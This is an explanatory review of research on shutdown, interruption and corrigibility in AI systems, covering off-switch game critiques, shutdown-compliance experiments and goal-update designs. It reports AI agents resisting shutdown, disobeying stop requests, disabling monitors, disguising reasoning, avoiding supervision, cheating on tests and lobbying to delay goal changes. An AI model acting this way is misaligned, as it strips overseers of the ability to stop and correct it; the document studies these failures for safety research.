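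These signals are also ambiguous. An overseer who pushes the robot's arm upwards may want it further from the crate below or closer to the shelf above. If she moves the crate instead, she makes it clearer which object worried her. If she takes over, she demonstrates a whole series of actions, but they may only show how to get out of trouble.

Showing a system the right action appears to teach it more per correction than other kinds of feedback. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) compared several kinds in three environments, with ten trials of each. A teacher corrected the system whenever its error rose above a threshold. The system consistently needed the fewest corrections when the teacher supplied the right action. It also stopped improving once its errors stayed below the threshold, so a system that learns only from interventions can become no better than its overseer requires.

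*Q-OIL* (2026) learned faster from takeovers and needed less human effort in tests with people, both in simulation and on real robots, even when some corrections were poor.

A person can name the fault directly by speaking or typing a correction. In a user study in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a simulated robot arm and typed the kind of correction that might keep coffee away from electronics. The robot used each correction to change its internal representation of the task. A correction could fix the robot's behaviour at once, but a later change in the surroundings sometimes exposed another misunderstanding.

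The researchers then combined these typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and the robot adapted even when the wording was imprecise. But they had told participants which preference to teach. An overseer who stops a robot because something looks wrong may not be able to say what she wants as clearly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that emergency stops alone can't teach a system a reward function, and recommends using them only to supplement other feedback.

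Stops can still greatly speed up learning if the system already has a reward function. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019), an emergency stop reset the agent when it strayed outside the situations an expert would consider useful. With these resets, existing algorithms learned faster, sometimes ten or more times faster. The agent didn't need to know why it was stopped, because the reward already defined its goal and the stops only limited where it explored.

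### Why people interrupt coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often users interrupted Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in ordinary use between late 2025 and early 2026. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

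Experienced users also let the agent work with less supervision. Newer users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that people who approve each action have less need to interrupt. So the fact that experienced users interrupt more often doesn't necessarily mean that the agent makes more mistakes for them.

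Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

In the last three rows, which make up 19% of interruptions, users had changed what they wanted to happen next, so an agent that treated these interruptions as complaints would draw the wrong conclusion. The largest category mixes at least two of the warehouse robot's reasons, since missing context calls for a new belief and a correction may call for a new goal. The table also depends on Claude's judgement of why people interrupted it, which Anthropic's researchers couldn't check because privacy rules prevented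 them from reading the conversations.

An independent dataset gives a similar rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, about ten times as many, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. So people mostly let an agent finish and then explain the problem in words, which gives it much more information than a stop would.

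Many interruptions concerned something the agent had not done yet. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, although this step makes up only 0.1% of the agents' tool use. The forward-looking model of a stop fits these cases well, because the user stepped in before the agent changed any code.

Other interruptions were objections to work under way. One user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. The user never explained the error, so the agent had to infer that the installation was the problem. In other sessions the user said nothing more after interrupting. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that interruptions ending the session early were among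 the most common failures.

An agent can also find out what is wrong by asking before anyone stops it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common than questions, which appeared in only about 3% of turns.

The developers in *SWE-chat* were early users of a particular logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the tool maker's own code. The dataset also leaves out sessions whose output a developer abandoned completely, so it may miss many cases where people stopped an agent because its work was useless.

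### Does giving a reason make a model more likely to stop?

Several experiments have varied what language models are told about a shutdown, though most changed the instructions and not the reason. Schlatter and colleagues added instructions to the maths experiment in which three models usually resisted shutdown. Thorstad reports that telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the models were also told to comply even if doing so interfered with their task, but it fell to 2% when they were told that shutdown took priority over everything else. None of these instructions included a reason for the shutdown.

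Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro under a stricter test that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned the model that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, and to 100% when they also made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems and explained how to comply.

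Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied when told that a newer model would replace them. Thorstad takes this as evidence that explaining a shutdown helps, but the clearer instructions had already produced full compliance, so adding a reason could not have increased it. The result shows only that telling these models they would be replaced did not make them resist.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to different requests to stop. The researchers inserted a request partway through records of agents working on software tasks and observed what each model did next. One version simply asked the model to stop. The others announced an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure that required the computing resources elsewhere, a shutdown signal, the cancellation of the task, or a nearly exhausted budget of tokens (the units of text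 a model processes). The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

The researchers ran 63,000 tests on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on sessions from *SWE-chat*. Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests to stop on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the *SWE-chat* sessions. In all three settings, they complied most reliably when told that the task was cancelled. In the *SWE-chat* sessions, they disobeyed 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop.

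A cancelled task gives a model nothing to finish, which may explain the difference. The model was even told in the message that nobody would use its changes. Giving a reason can also backfire, as on SWE-bench Verified, where the warning about the token budget led to the most disobedience. One model, Kimi K3, treated the order to stop as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

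The wording had a larger effect when the researchers removed the signature check. Without it, models on Terminal-Bench 2 disobeyed 31.1% of the token-budget warnings but 3.1% of the emergency halts from a human overseer. The six messages also differ in tone, urgency and claimed authority, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the stated reason.

A reason also makes a difference only if the model believes the message. On Terminal-Bench 2, models most often explained disobeying by saying that the request looked suspicious (38.6% of cases). Models can be too trusting as well. When Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised stop request in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 tests, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did. Qwen had also disobeyed more genuine requests on this benchmark than any other model. In the *SWE-chat* sessions,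 60.8% of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed the sender by verifying the signature.

None of the six requests described the agent's work as wrong or harmful. They most resemble the warehouse stoppages for maintenance or a change of plan, which teach a robot little about what people want. Each test also ended with the model's response to the request, so a model that understood the reason would get the same score as one that merely obeyed. To measure learning, researchers would have to stop an agent because of a specific fault, explain the fault to only some copies of the agent, and then give all the copies a similar task.

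## When does learning from a stop do harm?

Learning from a stop does harm when a system draws the wrong conclusion from it, or learns something that gives it a reason to ignore the stop or prevent the next one. "The Off-Switch Game" showed that a suitably uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone. But the proof assumes that the robot's possible goals include the right one, that it makes a single decision, and that its overseer knows how good the action is. Critics have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and in several of their examples people would have been better off with a system that simply halted.

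### A sign error in the reward function

A system can learn that its plan is bad only if it considers some goal under which the plan would be bad. Carey built an example in which a programming error rules this out. The system chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which.

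In 90% of cases the system has the right formula and uses the human's recommendations to work out θ. In the other 10% the formula contains a sign error, and the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are larger than 1, so the faulty system chooses the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it concludes about θ.

The error coincides with θ = 1 in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of these, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, so they contribute at most 1.9. The game's expected value to her is therefore negative whatever she does.

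Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the system has set out on the risky path but before the damage occurs. The faulty system still expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down. It assumes that the human on rare occasions gives a random instruction, so it can treat the order as one of these. It continues, and the −2.5 is unchanged.

The result changes if designers build the system to obey a shutdown order whatever it infers. The human can then always recommend the safe action, and order a shutdown if the system chooses the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, so the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

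Carey also tried several variations on the hard-wired stop:

| Design | Expected value for the human |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey | Negative, whatever she does |
| Hard-wired to obey | 0.9 |
| Hard-wired, but the system can take a route on which the stop doesn't work | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because a working system shuts down too |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, and the other route costs a little | 0.9 |
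| The same, with compensation for shutting down, and the other route gains a little | Negative |

Hard-wiring a system to obey a shutdown order only determines what it does once the order arrives. If a faulty system can reach its goal by a route that avoids the off switch, it has a reason to take that route. Compensating it for being shut down removes that reason only if the route has no other benefit.

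A defender of uncertainty-based designs can reply that the faulty system was not uncertain enough. If its designers had given it a 10% doubt about the sign in its formula, and the human gave the wrong order 0.5% of the time, a shutdown order would have raised the probability of the disastrous case from 5% to about 91%. Continuing would then have had an expected value of about −43, so the system would have shut down.

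This works because the designers anticipated a sign error. Carey replies that they would have to anticipate every error that could matter, including mistakes in the prior, in how much the system discounts the future, and in how it classifies actions. No real system can reason about all possible worlds and goals, so programmers will use approximations, which can contain bugs.

Carey describes an error that a proposed safeguard would miss. Milli and colleagues had suggested that a system follow human orders for a trial period and check whether its model predicted them. If the predictions were poor, it would defer to the human from then on. In Carey's example, the system's model treats two different actions as the same one. When the human repeatedly chooses one of them, the system predicts "the action" every time and passes the check. After the trial period, it always carries out the worse of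 the two. If the better one was shutting down, the system will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey concludes that a stop should depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, and not on the whole system being correct, because fewer parts then have to work. If a stop needs 50 components to work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working, the stop has only about a 60% chance of working, compared with 99% if it needs just one.

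The module must be able to override the system's actions, and the rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Carey also wants the system to have some small incentive to keep the module, and all this to hold even if the reward function or the prior is wrong. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework behind the off-switch game, so his objection is to relying on inference for the stop itself. A system could halt because the module halts it and still learn from the order afterwards.

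### A shutdown order in a longer game

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that accepts a stop gives up only the action it proposed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* notes that Freedman and Gleave relaxed this assumption in 2022. A game of 100 rounds shows why the assumption matters. In each round the robot can propose action a, which is worth −1 to the overseer, or action b, which is worth +1, but it knows neither value. It proposes a, and she tells it to shut off.

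If this were the only round, the robot would do best to obey. But 99 rounds remain, and the robot has learned only that a is bad. Shutting off would end the game. If the robot stays on and does nothing until the next round, it can then propose b. Proposing b carries no risk because the overseer can reject it. If b is good, the robot can earn 99. Even if the robot gives b only a 1% chance of being good, staying on has an expected value of 0.99, compared with 0 for shutting off.

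So the robot disobeys its overseer and stays on after she tells it to shut off. It has correctly learned that she objected to a, and it will not do a again.

Giving the overseer another reply, "wait", fixes this. It means that the robot should not carry out this action but may stay on. An overseer who knows that b is good will now answer "wait" when the robot proposes a. If she says "shut off" instead, the robot can infer that b isn't worth doing either. It then has nothing to gain from staying on, so it obeys.

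The problem in the original game came from using one signal both to reject an action and to switch the robot off. Because the overseer could only say no with the "shut off" signal, the robot could reasonably take that signal as a no and carry on. With separate signals, the overseer can teach the robot something without giving a command she doesn't mean.

Even with the repair, the robot obeys only because of what it infers. Suppose it thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, and that an overseer who should say "wait" says "shut off" by mistake 10% of the time. After "shut off", the probability that b is good is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. With 99 rounds left, staying on to ask about b could be worth about 9, so the robot stays on. A robot that treats "shut off" purely as a command would halt, and it could still learn from "wait".

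The robot's disobedience is fairly mild. It stops doing what the overseer objected to and asks before trying anything else. Many people would prefer this in a household assistant to a machine that switches itself off at every "no". The disobedience is dangerous mainly when the overseer wants the robot off for a reason unrelated to its proposals, such as an overheating battery.

Longer games also make the overseer's task harder, because she is more likely to misjudge a plan with many steps than a single action. A robot that accounts for this has more reason to discount her answers. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then she would have to approve every action, even picking up a mug.

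### Running out of uncertainty

Every informative stop reduces the uncertainty that gave the robot a reason to accept being stopped. In the earlier example of an action worth either +10 or −20, a robot that was 99% sure the action was good would wait for the overseer only if the overseer erred less than about 2% of the time. At 99.9% sure, the limit falls to about 0.2%, so a robot that has learned a lot about what people want may no longer wait for any overseer.

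A capable system could reach this point without ever being stopped, by studying people. Yudkowsky calls the resulting obstacle the problem of fully updated deference. *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right and believes that humans know. When people move to shut it down, it should infer that it is pursuing the wrong goal and that they will do better without it. But it could instead avoid the shutdown, learn which goal is right by observing people, and then pursue that goal itself.

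Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want one of three things: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people are unlikely to want blue paperclips, but it still considers red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely.

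Suppose the AI values the best possible outcome under the correct theory at 1 and the wrong product at 0. Guessing is then worth 0.5, and so is making half of each. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want, which might be worth 0.6 by the AI's standards, so shutting down is better than guessing. But if the AI evades the switch, finds out which product people want and makes it, the outcome is worth nearly 1. The AI therefore resists shutdown unless evading the switch reduces that value by more than about 0.4.

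The AI can resist shutdown before it has finished learning. If it foresees that it will later know enough to do better than its overseers, it already has a reason to stay on. In Yudkowsky's view, a sufficiently intelligent AI with an uncertain goal will therefore resist shutdown much as an AI with a fixed goal would.

One objection is that an AI that correctly knew what people want would not need to be stopped. If it refused to shut down, it would be because people were making a mistake, and they would later be glad it had refused. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this. If designers could specify a starting point from which an AI would reliably learn the right goal, they would only have to build it and let it run. But he argued in 2017 that no formal proposal for such a starting point had survived criticism.

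The danger is an AI that learns everything it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten imagines one that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, hears that it is red, and makes red paperclips. It never doubts its basic goal, like the earlier agent that was unsure only which drugs would satisfy people. This is Carey's sign error in another form, because in both cases the goals the system considers possible leave out the one people have.

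*Problem of fully updated deference* considers several ways to keep the AI uncertain:

- Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. But it defers only because it expects people to pursue that goal well once it is off, and if they do, their behaviour gives the goal away.
- People might behave in a way that serves all the remaining possible goals fairly well, so that watching them reveals little. But an AI could probably find a plan that serves all of those goals better.
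- The AI's uncertainty could have nothing to do with human behaviour. It would then have no reason to defer to people, and once it had no more to learn it would simply act on the average of the possible goals.

Yudkowsky wants an AI that suspects its own reasoning will lead it to the wrong goal even after it takes that suspicion into account. He does not know how to build one.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", disputed the argument in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He said that an AI which starts from a weak prior and gradually converges would let itself be switched off, for the reasons the original paper gives. He also thought the criticism undervalued the progress made by having a machine look for human values instead of writing them down. He compared this to using an algorithm to find the square root of a trillion-digit number instead of guessing it. Yudkowsky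 agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but replied that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, the AI will still pursue that goal and resist shutdown.

How long an AI stays uncertain about what people want also depends on what they know that it can't find out. A parent is far more capable than a small child, yet stops at once when the child cries, because the child knows where it hurts. An AI might depend on people's knowledge for a long time, particularly if their preferences keep changing. It would then still have reason to obey a stop, but only on matters where it still thinks people know better.

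### When a small chance of error is enough

A confident system may stop deferring to people long before it is certain, because people sometimes give misleading answers. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob can book it, do nothing, or ask her and do as she says.

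Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel and, if she does, it is worth 45 on average. Now let ε be the probability that her answer is misleading. She may misspeak, deceive herself or lie for strategic reasons, or Rob may mishear her. Asking is then worth:

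0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε is more than about 1.2%, and Rob books the hotel without asking.

The limit depends heavily on what Rob already believes. Neth also gives an example, taken from Russell, in which the value of the booking ranges from −40 to 60. If Alice answers correctly, asking is worth 18, while booking at once is worth 10. By the same calculation, Rob would keep asking unless Alice's answers were misleading more than about 31% of the time.

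| Possible value of the booking | Chance that Alice wants it | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | About 1.2% |

Neth uses the second row to distinguish learning from deferring. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel even after a refusal. Rob is therefore willing to listen to Alice but not to obey her, which is little help to an overseer who wants to be able to stop a machine.

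Some systems might prefer not to learn from a stop. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Neth points out that such agents sometimes do better, by their own standards, if they avoid information. Exact updating also takes too much computation for large problems, and an agent that knows it may update badly can have a reason to refuse evidence.

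One objection is that Rob is right not to ask, because if Rob has good grounds for its confidence and Alice is sometimes unreliable, booking the hotel serves her better on average. Wängberg and colleagues similarly observe that a robot that thinks a human is too irrational to know what is good for her will not want to let her decide, even though it is trying to help her. Neth agrees that the reasoning is sound if Rob's prior is sound. But uncertainty-based designs were meant to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to write down.

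Rob might still defer in nearly all cases. Neth doubts that this is enough, since a single failure could be irreversible. He also sees no reason to assume that failures would be rare when people so often send misleading signals about what they want. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which an AI's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. The more confident the AI is that people would accept the orange sky, the less likely it is to ask them.

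Neth concludes that uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that AI systems can be switched off, but he doesn't recommend giving them a fixed goal instead. He thinks it may still be right to teach them what people want as they go along.

### When each side sees only part of the situation

In the off-switch game, the overseer knows exactly how good the robot's proposed action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and shows that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational overseer whose interests it fully shares.

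In one of its examples, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one of the versions. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

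| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the user has to decide without knowing which code the AI has. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she says yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

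The user and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user again says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases are now worth 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 7/4. No other policy does as well, so the best AI for this user runs the code without asking her half the time.

The example also shows how a stop can teach a system the opposite of what the overseer intended. Suppose the AI has legacy code and asks whether to run it, and the user says no. She would refuse only on version 1.0, where legacy code works, so her refusal proves that running the code would be worth +3. An AI free to act on what it learned would run the code because she had told it not to.

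In this game people gain from the AI's disobedience, so the game isn't a straightforward argument for making the stop uninformative. If the AI always asked and always obeyed, the user would lose 3/4 on average. But she can't tell this AI apart from one that ignores her for worse reasons, and the model assumes the AI shares her goals. If it had Carey's sign error, it would bypass her just as confidently.

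A natural remedy would be for the AI to tell the user which code it has. She could then make the right decision every time, and the AI could safely leave it to her. The paper proves that a side that knows everything the other side knows can always make the decision. Partial remedies are less dependable, because opening a limited channel between the two or giving the AI less information can make the AI defer less often. These results cover a single decision with free feedback, so they don't show how often such cases would arise in practice.

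One response is to replace the single shared utility with a small set of separate ones. Nayebi shows in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that this is enough to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that his approach doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

### Changing the evidence instead of the behaviour

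A system that learns from stops can get stopped less often by correcting its mistakes or by making it harder for the overseer to object. If every stop carries a penalty, a robot that crushes boxes gains as much from working where its supervisor can't see it as from handling the boxes gently.

An uncertainty-based design should be less prone to this, because the robot treats what people want as a fact that it can discover but not change. In the first warehouse robot example, the robot began with a 10% belief that people objected to a lift. This rose to 64% after a press and fell to about 2% without one. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two results average 10%, so the robot can't expect any lift to shift its belief in the direction it would like. If it disconnects the button and accounts for having done so, it learns nothing from the absence of a press and its belief stays at 10%.

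But the protection depends on the robot's model of the overseer. If the model doesn't include the possibility that the button is disconnected, the robot counts every uninterrupted lift as approval. Its estimate of the probability of an objection falls to 2.3% after one lift and 0.5% after two, although nobody could have stopped either lift.

In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described the general problem that an agent that updates its values from experience is also selecting its future values. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, but only 1 if it is to be a doctor.

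They call a learning process unriggable if nothing the agent does can change, on average, the reward function it ends up with. In symbols, the following sum must be the same for every policy π:

Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average reward function that the agent would hold after that history. The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can help it discover the right goal but can't change it.

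If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is then riggable, and the child will ask the mother even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides which colour it plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The swap leaves it equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

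The researchers then trained agents in a small gridworld where a robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The robot could ask either parent first, and they treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner did | Value by its own estimate | True value | True value for the repaired learner |
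|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother to hear an answer it could predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for a system that learns from stops. The robot could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but its goal would change only once it heard them say so. Until then it gave equal weight to both careers, so it avoided the question and took the money. A robot that expects its overseer to object has the same reason to stay away from her if its goal changes only when she presses the button.

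The repaired learner in the last column pursues a counterfactual goal, the one it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. In these tests, that policy was to go straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would gain nothing. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent question is whether the overseer would have pressed a working button if she had watched the whole lift, and hiding from her doesn't change the answer.

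This repair makes the system harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. An engineer who stops a robot because its learning rule is wrong, and then rewrites the rule, is making a change that an uninfluenceable process excludes. If a stop leaves the system's goal unchanged, the system can't use the stop to steer itself towards an easier goal, though it may still have other reasons to mislead its overseer, as indifferent agents do.

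## Can a system be corrected without inferring anything from being stopped?

People can correct a system that infers nothing from being stopped, as long as they provide the correction in some other way. Someone can replace the system's goal, developers can find the fault and change the system before restarting it, or the overseer can tell it a fact about its task. The stop then only has to halt the system, so it doesn't matter whether the system would have misread the reason for it, but someone else has to work out what was wrong.

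### A button that changes the goal

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an imagined agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, which earn a reward of 2 each, or ten electric cars, which earn 1 each. People gradually turn against petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. The agent then switches to electric cars, as intended.

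The agent can also lobby for a later button press. In one version, it makes one fewer petrol car, worth 2, in each step it spends lobbying, and this delays the press by 0.6 of a step. A full step of delay earns 20 instead of 10, so each round of lobbying gains about 6 before discounting. In Holtman's simulation, the agent lobbied during almost every step before the press. When each round could delay the press by a full step, the agent put it off until the end of the factory's life.

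Holtman's remedy resembles the compensating term in utility indifference. When people press the button, the agent receives a single payment:

Payment = V(old goal) − V(new goal)

V(old goal) is the reward the agent would have received from then on if it had kept the old goal, and V(new goal) is the reward it can get under the new one. With ten steps left and no discounting, these are 200 and 100, so the extra reward is 100 and the agent ends up with 200 either way. With this extra reward, the agent never lobbied, however powerful lobbying was. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the rest.

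Soares and colleagues found that an indifferent agent may not preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes part of this problem to their model, which put the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman's agent can lose or rewrite its reward function, so it has a reason to protect all of it, including the part that applies only after someone presses the shutdown button.

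A large enough incentive can overcome this protection. Holtman offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted the payment rule, and it refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering the reward function, the agent required 5,006 cars, because the first 5,000 only offset the penalty. An even larger penalty could make the agent devote many resources to guarding against events as unlikely as a meteorite strike, and would also make it easier to extort. The button needs protection too, because the agent pressed or disabled it if doing so made the factory even 1% more productive.

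### A goal that accepts any update

In Holtman's factory, the designers write both goals before starting the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that lets people send a new goal at any time and treats a shutdown as one kind of update.

The method begins by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost. This looks like a step in the wrong direction, but an agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend effort on disabling a button or deceiving its overseer. The designers then remove the reason to refuse, by giving the agent this reward for each action a:

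Reward = Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Q(a, refuse) is the total reward the original goal would bring if the agent took action a and refused every update. If the agent accepts updates, it still receives this amount plus a small bonus, δ. It receives the whole reward as soon as it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it loses nothing if someone then changes its goal.

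Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to a warehouse robot. On the direct route there is a 90% chance that it receives a shutdown signal. It can disable the signal first, which costs 1. With δ = 0.5, its options are worth:

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 1 | 10.5 |
| Disable the signal, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
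| Disable the signal, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot takes the direct route under both goals, but it ignores the signal under the original goal and obeys it under the transformed one. It then earns the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

Rubi Hudson, the paper's author, tested the method on agents that had to cross a tile where a shutdown signal appeared 90% of the time. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. The transformed agents accepted the shutdown in 89% of runs, almost every time a signal appeared. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6%. Rewarding them four times as much for shutting down as for reaching the goal raised this only to 9%. Hudson also trained agents that had no way to refuse, and in 63% of runs they pressed a button that disabled the signal.

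A second experiment tested a change of goal instead of shutdown. An agent earned reward for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but if it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it was usually updated to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update in about 98% of cases. Agents that had no way to refuse learned to avoid supervision. On a map with plenty of fruit, they picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits while unsupervised and 0.3 under supervision.

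An agent in a complex world can't calculate Q exactly, so the method requires it to learn to predict the reward it would get if it refused updates. This means leaving some updates unapplied during training. Like Holtman's design, the method also fails to discourage the agent from blocking updates in ways that don't reduce its reward. Designers therefore have to make sure that interfering with the update channel always reduces the agent's reward.

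### Errors that the new goal doesn't mention

An agent with a replaceable goal can accept being stopped and still be as faulty as before. Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. He told the models either to pass the tests or to pursue the transformed version of that goal. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat, but the models could disable it under either instruction.

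| What the models did | Told to pass the tests | Told to pursue the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 87% | 92% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73% | 1% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17% | 0.1% |

The monitor caught almost all of the cheating, and the models stopped trying to evade it. But they cheated as often as before, because nothing in their new instructions made cheating less attractive. Someone would still have had to give them a goal that ruled out cheating.

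Such a goal contains only what its author put in. Suppose a supervisor stops the warehouse robot because it crushes glass, and a developer adds a penalty of 20 for each broken glass. The robot now handles glass gently, but it still scratches furniture. If it had inferred from the stop that the supervisor dislikes damage to goods, it might have spared the furniture too. The advantage of the penalty is certainty, since the robot doesn't have to decide whether the supervisor pressed the button because of the glass or because a colleague was in the aisle.

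Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute question whether replacing a goal is different from learning one. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the shutdown button as one more yes-or-no answer that an AI adds to its preferences after observing people. The researchers wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem". On this view, an agent that lets people change its goal has the same incentives as one that learns from them. It may remove the machinery that updates its goal, or manipulate people into sending an update that is easy to satisfy.

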